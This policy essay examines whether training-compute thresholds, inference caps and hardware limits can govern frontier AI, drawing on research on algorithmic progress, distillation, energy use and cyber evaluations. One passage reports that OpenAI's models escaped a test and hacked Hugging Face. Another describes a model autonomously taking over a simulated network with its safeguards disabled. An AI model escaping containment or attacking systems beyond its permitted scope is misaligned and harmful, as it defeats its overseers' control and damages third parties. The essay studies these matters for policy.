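Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and $s$ sets its steepness for that test. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores gave an ability of 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

They then related ability to training compute:

$$A = k \ln C + b$$

The number $k$ measures how much compute helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. To find $k$, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share their methods and differ in compute, so the slope isolates the effect of compute. The average was $k = 0.168$, which means that a tenfold larger run adds 0.39 points. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

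$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The same formula says that a developer who had kept GPT-4's methods would have needed about 500 times GPT-4's compute to match GPT-5.

The sixfold figure is a central estimate in a range that runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Each Llama family has only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. A smaller $k$ means that less of the progress is due to compute and more to better methods. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the highest scores, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

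Test scores depend partly on how much computation a model uses when it answers, so some of the measured sixfold gain may come from more computation at run time. The most capable models since late 2024 have all been reasoning models, so the estimate already includes much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Multiplying the sixfold gain by a separate factor for that training would count much of that benefit twice. The estimate does not cover distillation in the same way, because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of this part of the analysis.

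Their formula also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which seems to be false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the combined benefit of a series of innovations at very small scale, around $10^{15}$ FLOP, and found only a 7.9-fold gain over an older type of network called an LSTM. In an extrapolation to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, just one of those innovations, the switch from LSTMs to the transformer design behind today's language models, accounts for a 352-fold gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which one technique is worth 1.1-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP and fourfold at $10^{25}$. If real techniques behave like this, the newest methods help a developer with a huge cluster more than one with a small cluster, and the compute needed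 for a given ability should fall more slowly once it is already low.

### What happens to a fixed line

At six times a year, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today takes $10^{25}$ after $\ln 10 / \ln 6 = 1.29$ years, or about 15 months. After three years it takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6^3} = 4.6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, the cost of the run drops from $140 million to about $640,000. The table repeats the calculation across the range Ho and colleagues found.

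| Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | $10^{26}$ |
| 4× | 20 months | $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 6× | 15 months | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 20× | 9 months | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 50× | 7 months | $8 \times 10^{20}$ |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast, because four A100 chips could do $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in about a week at full speed, and nobody expects to rebuild a frontier model that way in 2029. But legislators have a problem even at the fourfold rate, because a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP stops covering today's frontier abilities well before most legislatures would amend it.

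Better methods also help the developers with the most compute, who can use them to build models with new abilities instead of matching existing models with less compute. So the first model with a given dangerous ability may still come from a large training run, even if later ones come from small runs.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Reinforcement learning has since become a second large stage of training. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, including incorrect text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers. Because the pretrained model often has the relevant knowledge already, a small amount of reinforcement learning can make it much more capable.

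Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on top of it. The score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but this is an informed guess because OpenAI hasn't published the figure.

On the ability scale above, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28, a gain of 0.51. With $k = 0.168$, using 10% more compute in the ordinary way should add only 0.016 points. A gain of 0.51 would ordinarily take about 21 times the compute, just above the top of the 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler allowed for all later improvements. Some of the gain comes from o1 thinking longer when it answers, so training alone was equivalent to less than a 21-fold increase, but a FLOP count that rises by 10% still misses most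 of the gain.

The numbers are firmer for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used a fifth as much compute as the underlying model's pretraining.

Developers responded by using far more compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports tenfold growth every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace can't last, because a stage that begins at a tenth of pretraining compute needs only about one more tenfold increase to equal it, and xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the developer's total supply of chips. The large early gains from a small amount of compute may therefore have been partly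 a one-off.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in the same month, but their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none. The timing is consistent with reasoning models having caused the acceleration, but doesn't establish that they did.

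### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to copy a large "teacher" model. Ordinary text gives the student only the word that came next, but a teacher can give a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 90% for one, 6% for another and almost nothing for the rest. The student therefore learns more from each token and needs less compute to reach a given level of capability.

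DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP, the student would take $3 \times 10^{24}$, well under the European threshold. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for larger models. But the largest developers now use distillation too, and Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from a much bigger one called Behemoth.

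Epoch AI identifies three amounts of compute that contribute to a distilled model: the student's training, the teacher's training, and the teacher's work in producing the probabilities. Rules usually count only the first. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters learned from 20 trillion tokens, and a student with 50 billion parameters then learns from the teacher's probabilities on 10 trillion tokens:

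| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | $3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Running the teacher on the student's data | $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Training the teacher | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Total | $1.43 \times 10^{26}$ |

The student's official training compute could be $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations or nearly fifty times that, depending on whether the teacher's training is included. The low figure leaves out the teacher's training, which is the source of most of the student's ability. The high figure would count that training again for each new student, and it would put every student of a large teacher above the American threshold, including a toy model that learned almost nothing.

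When a law regulates companies, distillation within one company matters less than these figures suggest. A developer that trained the teacher model has already crossed California's compute threshold and must have a safety framework if its revenue is high enough, whatever it does with the student model. The law leaves a gap when the student belongs to another developer, which may not have crossed the threshold itself.

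Synthetic data raises the same difficulty in a milder form, since the student model trains on text the teacher generated but not on the teacher's output probabilities. Generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, and the text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model from another company. Epoch AI calls phi-4 an extreme case. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Biden's executive order did not.

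Counting the FLOP spent on generating text may also miss the more valuable ways that models help train other models. Moonshot AI used models to produce practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers use models to filter and grade training data, and train separate reward models to judge attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers attributed much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to such a model. Epoch AI says that existing rules leave out the compute used for reward models. The preamble to the EU's AI Act seems broad enough to include it, but a regulator would have to decide how to divide one reward model's compute among all the models it helped to train.

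### Starting from an existing model

A developer can avoid most of the training compute by downloading a finished model and improving it. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's base model, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining it took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero took about a fifth of that, or $6.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Another company could download the base model and attempt the same improvement using only the compute for reinforcement learning.

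Under the European Commission's guidelines, that company would generally not count as the provider of a new model, because a fifth is less than the required third. The modification that raised the competition score from 10% to 71% would have been too small to count. The one-third rule is also hard to apply to a chain of modifications. If four companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, the final model has had 2.2 times the original training compute, although no single company added a third.

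Companies also reuse their own models, which makes it unclear what counts as one model. Developers sometimes release one version, continue its pretraining, and release the result under a new version number. The later version's training compute could include everything since the start of training or only what was used since the previous release. A per-model threshold needs a rule for this, because a developer who can choose how to count can easily stay under the threshold.

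### What Anthropic disclosed

Frontier developers usually keep their training compute secret, so until recently the argument relied on outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage and said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used.

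The same day, the company's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a longer post that is mainly about whether developers should limit pretraining loss but also explains the low compute figures. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan attributes them to algorithmic progress, which has been the main source of capability growth over the past few years. Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research.

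Anthropic gave no figure for any individual model. It said "most", so its largest models could be above the legal threshold, and it didn't say which models were the "some that advanced the frontier" or by how much. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a later clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning, so its omission can't explain the low numbers. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than $10^{26}$, as Opus 5.5 probably did, and that several earlier Opus models used less. Nesov had previously guessed $3 \times 10^{26}$ for the Opus 4 models, counted in 8-bit operations, and now thinks that was too high, so even an informed outsider could misjudge whether a model exceeds the legal threshold.

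If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, those models keep Anthropic a frontier developer in California, and its smaller models are exempt only from the duties that apply to individual models. Kaplan's forecast is a bigger problem for the law, because a company whose runs all stayed under $10^{26}$ would have no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, no matter how capable its models or how large its revenue.

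McCandlish also blamed the $10^{26}$ threshold for a gap that had already appeared in California's law, SB 53. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The compute threshold may not be the only reason, since a hack can be alarming without coming near the casualties or damage that SB 53 requires for a catastrophic risk.

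IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks Anthropic's proposed threshold of $10^{25}$ could affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The proposal is therefore some evidence of good faith. But the belief also flatters the company, and outsiders can't check it while other developers keep their figures secret.

### Compute as a research resource

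The connection between capability and the total compute used in one training run has weakened, but compute still matters. In 机器之心's account, Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

A single training run can be a small part of an AI company's compute spending. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute and infrastructure costs are nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 70 runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Much of the money goes to serving customers, but a company can spend the rest on many experiments and still produce a model below the threshold.

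Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how those experiments turn into progress:

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

With the same amount of labour from people and AI systems, four times the research compute makes progress 1.9 times as fast. That figure depends on assumed exponents, but it is plausible that more research compute speeds up progress, since researchers without chips can't find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli concludes that regulation should restrict compute for research. A per-run threshold doesn't restrict this compute, even though researchers use it to develop the better methods that later make the threshold obsolete.

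Developers may now be finding those methods faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research in October 2026. By Globaia's summary, METR found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. The evidence is hard to judge from outside because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. If algorithmic progress did double in pace, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, and the compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in less than eight months.

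This also matters for international agreements. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal to make better algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller hidden clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that the most dangerous abilities may still need a lot of compute. If Fable 5 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes $10^{26}$ FLOP, which would take a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips more than nine months. After 15 more months of sixfold yearly progress, the same cluster would need one month, so the high compute requirement would delay the problem but not remove it.

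### Lowering the line or counting more

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer most of these objections by saying that thresholds can be updated, but the updates would have to be large and frequent. Heim and Koessler want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures, and the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission amend its threshold as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, a threshold of $10^{26}$ would have to fall to $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ after one year and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ after two to keep covering the same abilities. With an annual review, which Anthropic's framework suggests, the threshold would be up to six times too high just before each revision. If it kept falling, it would eventually cover training runs that a university department can afford, most of which will produce nothing dangerous.

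Whether a compute threshold should fall over time depends on its purpose. A government worried about a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, has to lower the threshold as that ability takes less training compute to reach. A government that wants early warning of new abilities should watch the largest training runs. Those runs keep growing, which is a reason to raise the threshold, so a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

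Counting the compute from every stage of training would fix the most obvious omissions, and the European rules already partly do this. But a simple total treats every FLOP as equally useful. For the total to reflect o1's 21-fold gain, each FLOP of its reinforcement learning would have to count as about 200 ordinary ones. With that weight, the total for a model like Grok 4, which had as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, would be about 100 times the unweighted count, which is absurd. The right weight evidently changes as developers do more reinforcement learning, and nobody has measured how. Epoch AI therefore doubts that adjusting the threshold will be enough. It argues that periodic updates could keep up if only pretraining were improving, but not if developers keep adding new parts to the training process.

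The most defensible case for compute thresholds is that they only have to pick out models worth a closer look. Epoch AI partly accepts this, and expects new capabilities to keep appearing where compute spending is highest. Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with that expectation if "spending" means a company's whole compute budget, but conflicts with it if it means the compute used in one training run. A threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP per model would have missed some of the models it was meant to find. A threshold of $10^{25}$ would catch more of them for now, but if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP in December 2026 will need less than $10^{25}$ from around March 2028.

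## Limits on the compute a deployed system may spend

A training-compute threshold does not count inference compute, which the model uses for every task after training. A model can often do harder tasks with more inference compute. The operator of an AI agent can cap this compute from outside. Unlike a penalty in the agent's objective, a cap stops the agent when it reaches the limit, because the software around it sends no more requests to the model.

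### What each cap meters

Evaluators cap an agent's steps, tokens, running time or spending, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the paper in March 2026.

A provider can count tokens exactly, but it has to decide which ones to count. At every step, an agent sends the model its whole history, including the files it has read. The provider caches most of the earlier processing to avoid repeating it. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the median request from GitHub's Copilot coding agent has 68,000 tokens of context, about 63,000 of them cached, and gets a reply of 247 tokens. At that size, a cap of a million tokens allows 14 requests if every token counts and 190 if only newly processed tokens do.

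Token counts are also a poor guide to energy. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) examined coding sessions in which cached tokens made up 94.8% of the total. An energy estimate that treated cached and fresh tokens separately was about 25 times as high as one from EcoLogits, an existing tool. Energy per token also depends on the model's size, since a model with a trillion active parameters does 20 times as much arithmetic for each new token as one with 50 billion.

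A spending cap allows for some of these differences. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* notes that Anthropic charges a tenth as much for a cached token as for a fresh one. Larger models also generally cost more. The cap limits the bill, but the same money buys more computation whenever prices fall.

Chip time and energy are harder to assign to one agent because a server usually works for many customers at once. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a server with two NVIDIA chips running the open model Qwen3.8-27B. When requests rose from one to 16 a second, output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, but the server's power rose only from 1,185 to 1,375 watts, so energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2. An agent with a fixed energy allowance would therefore get much more done on a busy server than on a quiet one. Energy use also has to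 be measured for the whole machine, because the chips' own energy counters missed 41–45% of the total.

A limit on power can make a limit on energy harder to meet. Luo and colleagues found that capping each chip at 400 watts didn't slow the model when it worked on one mathematics problem at a time. With a 300-watt cap, it ran 3.1 times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per token, because the rest of the server kept drawing power while the chips ran more slowly.

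If the agent can't tamper with the meter, any of these caps can guarantee that one account with one provider stays within its allowance, except for a possible overrun on the last request. The guarantee doesn't cover programs the agent has already started on other machines, or helpers that someone else pays for. The size of the allowance is also a poor guide to how much the agent can achieve within it.

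### How success changes with the budget

AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025 on hacking tasks, with far larger allowances than usual: up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI also gave the agents compaction software, which replaces old parts of the history with a summary so that a long run still fits in the model's memory. Older models improved somewhat with the extra allowance, and newer ones improved more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

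Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, a 50% success rate would take about 650 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so even 650 million tokens would cost less than $800.

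In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work beyond hacking. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. Each model attempted each task five times with the researchers telling it whether each answer was right, and five times without this feedback. The table compares the budgets that other evaluators typically use with the larger ones in the study.

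| Tasks | Upper end of typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

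The two large gains are uncertain, with error margins of 11.0 and 10.4 points, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems. Compute also matters for software, though the gains there are small. AISI's research summary *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software sets by about 25%, but typical evaluations of those tasks already allow most of the larger budget. HealthBench is an exception, since every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens.

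The scoring was generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers and an attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it wasn't. Someone who uses a model to answer an open question doesn't get that feedback, but a hacker gets something close to it because a break-in either works or fails. The results with feedback are therefore probably the better guide to hacking.

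McFadyen and colleagues also included earlier results on 71 hacking exercises and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The exercises allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten models tested were still improving at that limit. For The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, the limit was 100 million tokens, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million. AISI reported in April 2026 that the first model to complete it, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded in three of ten attempts.

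A cap of 10 million tokens would therefore have kept all those models from finishing that attack. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A low enough cap rules out long tasks for a given model. But newer models used fewer output tokens to solve tasks on four of the six sets that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, so a cap that stops one model from finishing a task may not stop a newer one.

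### A test is valid only for its budget

AISI summarizes a model's hacking ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in time horizons over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

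Both horizons are correct for the budgets at which they were measured. If a developer tests a model with 2.5 million tokens and reports that it can't do a ten-hour hacking task, the report is true of that budget, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about what a user willing to spend $60 could do with the model. AISI describes a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test stops. It now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", at which a model has stopped reaching harder tasks. That budget may be very large for hacking, since *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on simulated attacks, found no plateau in performance.

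An operator could try to keep a low-budget test valid by limiting users to the evaluators' budget. Capping each run would not be enough, because users can try again. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task with 2 million tokens and attempts are independent, 25 attempts use 50 million tokens and have a 72% chance of at least one success. Repetition doesn't help if the 5% instead means that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. The tasks that were solved only with more than 10 million tokens suggest that, for many hard tasks, repeating shorter runs would help little.

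But users can continue their work in a new run by asking the agent to summarize its progress and pasting in the summary, much as AISI's compaction software does within a single run. To limit the total compute, the cap would have to cover everything a user does, which would also restrict people who use the model heavily for ordinary work.

A per-run cap can still raise an attacker's cost per success, which Irregular measures with failed attempts included. Suppose each run uses its full allowance. If one run in 100 succeeds with a $5 allowance, a success costs $500. If one in five succeeds with $20, it costs $100. If one in four succeeds with $100, it costs $400, because the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. A $5 cap would therefore make this attack five times as expensive as it would be with $20 per run. That might deter a petty criminal, but hardly anyone who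 expected to make thousands of dollars from the attack.

### A cheap run with a large effect

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in all 12 of its runs. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The runs required very little spending. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

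The test conditions favoured the model. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't describe the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder within 15 hours. The costs cover only the use of the model, and a real attacker would have other expenses. Still, realistic conditions would have to raise the cost enormously before it approached the damage a company can suffer from losing its network.

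A cap of $168 per run would have stopped only about half the runs. Choosing a cap in advance would also have been hard, because the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and testing it would have given no reason to set a low one. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median cost of $429, and its successor did the same job for 61% less.

At the earlier assumptions of $2 per chip-hour, 1.4 kilowatts per chip and $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP/s, the median run comes to

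$$\frac{\$168}{\$2\ \text{per chip-hour}} = 84\ \text{chip-hours} \approx 118\ \text{kWh} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

OpenAI's prices presumably cover more than chips, so the true figures are probably lower. Even these estimates are only about a millionth of the energy and compute used in a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. An American household uses 118 kWh in four days.

### Energy per prompt and per task

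Ordinary work can use just as much energy. Zeke Hausfather, the climate scientist who wrote the Climate Brink article, logged eight weeks of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cached, and only 0.4% were output. Hausfather converted the token counts to electricity by three published methods and got between 70 and 330 kWh, with a best estimate of 170 kWh. He used the agent for data analysis and a few games, among other things. His best estimate is somewhat higher than the estimate for taking over AISI's network, so an energy meter could not be used to tell which user had broken into a company.

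Hausfather's average is about 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* reports it as 150 kilowatt-hours, a thousand times too much, and calls the average a median. The same article says this is 600 times the energy of a chatbot query, which would be 144 watt-hours using Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per query. At 150 kilowatt-hours each, the prompts over the eight weeks would have used 171,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to power an American household for 16 years.

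Figures for chatbots' energy use agree fairly well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure for ChatGPT in a June 2025 essay that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, but did not explain how OpenAI calculated it. Microsoft Research's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates the energy for large, well-run services. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also counts a share of the energy used to develop the model. The table compares these figures with those for agents and long reasoning.

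| Use | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Measured by Elsworth and colleagues |
| Median query to a large service | 0.31 Wh | Estimated by Microsoft Research |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Stated by Altman |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | 0.6 Wh | Estimated by Ostrovsky, with development included |
| Hard competition mathematics problem | 87 Wh | Measured by Luo and colleagues |
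| Average Claude Code prompt | 150 Wh | Estimated by Hausfather from token logs |
| Software repair task | 830 Wh | Measured by Luo and colleagues |

The last figure is high for such a small model because Luo and colleagues gave the agent a whole server to itself. The server used 63 times as much energy per output token for the agent as it did when busy with many short conversations. It also kept drawing power while the agent waited for tests to finish.

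Estimates of agents' energy use differ mainly because people use agents so differently. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) put a median Claude Code session at 41 watt-hours and 592,000 tokens, according to Hausfather, whose own median session used about 600 watt-hours and ten million tokens. A limit on energy per prompt would mean little, because one prompt can start a single reply or a day's work by several agents. Researchers seldom measure the energy directly. Most tests of agents report tokens or delay instead, according to *AgentStop* (2026), which describes a way to save energy by ending agents' runs early.

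### Why training rules leave inference out

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute. The compute thresholds in California's and New York's laws also count only training. Some of these laws impose duties that apply to models in use, such as reporting serious incidents, but no duty begins when a developer or customer has used a certain amount of compute to run a model.

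Leaving deployment compute out of the legal thresholds made sense when a few companies trained a few very large models and training largely determined what those models could do. Developers can also predict how much compute training will take, but not how much their customers will use. The resulting boundary is odd, though, because the European rules count the FLOP a model uses to write another model's training data and exclude the FLOP it uses to break into a network.

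Inference can also substitute for training. Ansari suggests, using illustrative numbers, that an ability that would take $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only $10^{24}$ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. The developer saves $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP once but uses more compute on every task. If each task takes an extra $10^{20}$ FLOP, the saving covers 990,000 tasks. A company with millions of customers might therefore use less compute overall by training the larger model, while someone who needs a dangerous ability only a few times would use far less with the smaller one, which falls below every legal threshold for systemic risk or frontier models.

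### What rules on inference would measure

The simplest rule would follow the training threshold and impose duties above a certain amount of inference compute per customer. This would work badly. The network takeover used $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and a threshold low enough to cover it would probably also cover Hausfather's eight weeks of work and the work of a great many other programmers and scientists.

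Most proposals would therefore record more than the amount of compute used. Ansari discusses requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. This is manageable for training because there are few customers and their jobs last for weeks. It is harder for inference, which involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software, that a user can spread over several accounts. Other proposals would verify which model a company is actually running, control what an agent may do while it runs, or monitor its written reasoning. These come closer to measuring what matters, but they can also expose what people ask a model in private, which a FLOP count does not.

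Ansari rates twenty such mechanisms and finds that fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. This is encouraging about the engineering, but the favourable ratings assume a cooperative company and a user of low or medium skill, so they don't show that a mechanism would withstand an attempt to cheat it. Ansari judges none of the twenty adequate against a government that runs its own models and wants to hide what it is doing.

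Models that anyone can download are a more common problem. Their users need no account with a provider and can retrain a model to remove its built-in restrictions. The server in Luo and colleagues' tests drew about 1,400 watts while its agent repaired software, less than many electric kettles. No regulator could find a machine like that from its electricity use, and its tokens would be capped only if its owner chose to set a limit.

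## Caps on chips, processing speed and electric power

A large data centre, unlike a single server, needs so much power and cooling that satellites can spot it. Several proposed treaties rely on this. They would ban the largest training runs worldwide, which only works if inspectors can find every site capable of such a run.

### A trigger and a prohibition

Compute thresholds in existing laws trigger duties, and a developer who accepts them can carry on, whereas a cap forbids the activity itself. The same number can serve as a threshold or a cap. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Biden's 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than $10^{20}$ operations a second with fast links between the chips. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes forbidding any AI system to run faster than $10^{20}$ FLOP/s.

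Mistakes in setting a cap do more harm than mistakes in setting a trigger. A trigger that is too low makes the developer of a harmless model do some unnecessary paperwork, but a cap that is too low prevents the model from being built, so nobody finds out whether it would have been harmless. The usual defence of compute thresholds is that they only select models for a closer look, which isn't true of caps.

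### Four proposals and their numbers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and lists compute limits for four of them. The lowest limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This nonprofit wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The other three proposals are Aguirre's essay, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI.

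| Proposal | Report, licence or monitor above | Prohibit above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{22}$ FLOP; clusters of more than 16 H100s | $10^{24}$ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP, as an example | No settled figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | $10^{25}$ FLOP; $10^{17}$ FLOP/s | $10^{27}$ FLOP; $10^{19}$ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | $10^{25}$ FLOP; $10^{18}$ FLOP/s | $10^{27}$ FLOP; $10^{20}$ FLOP/s |

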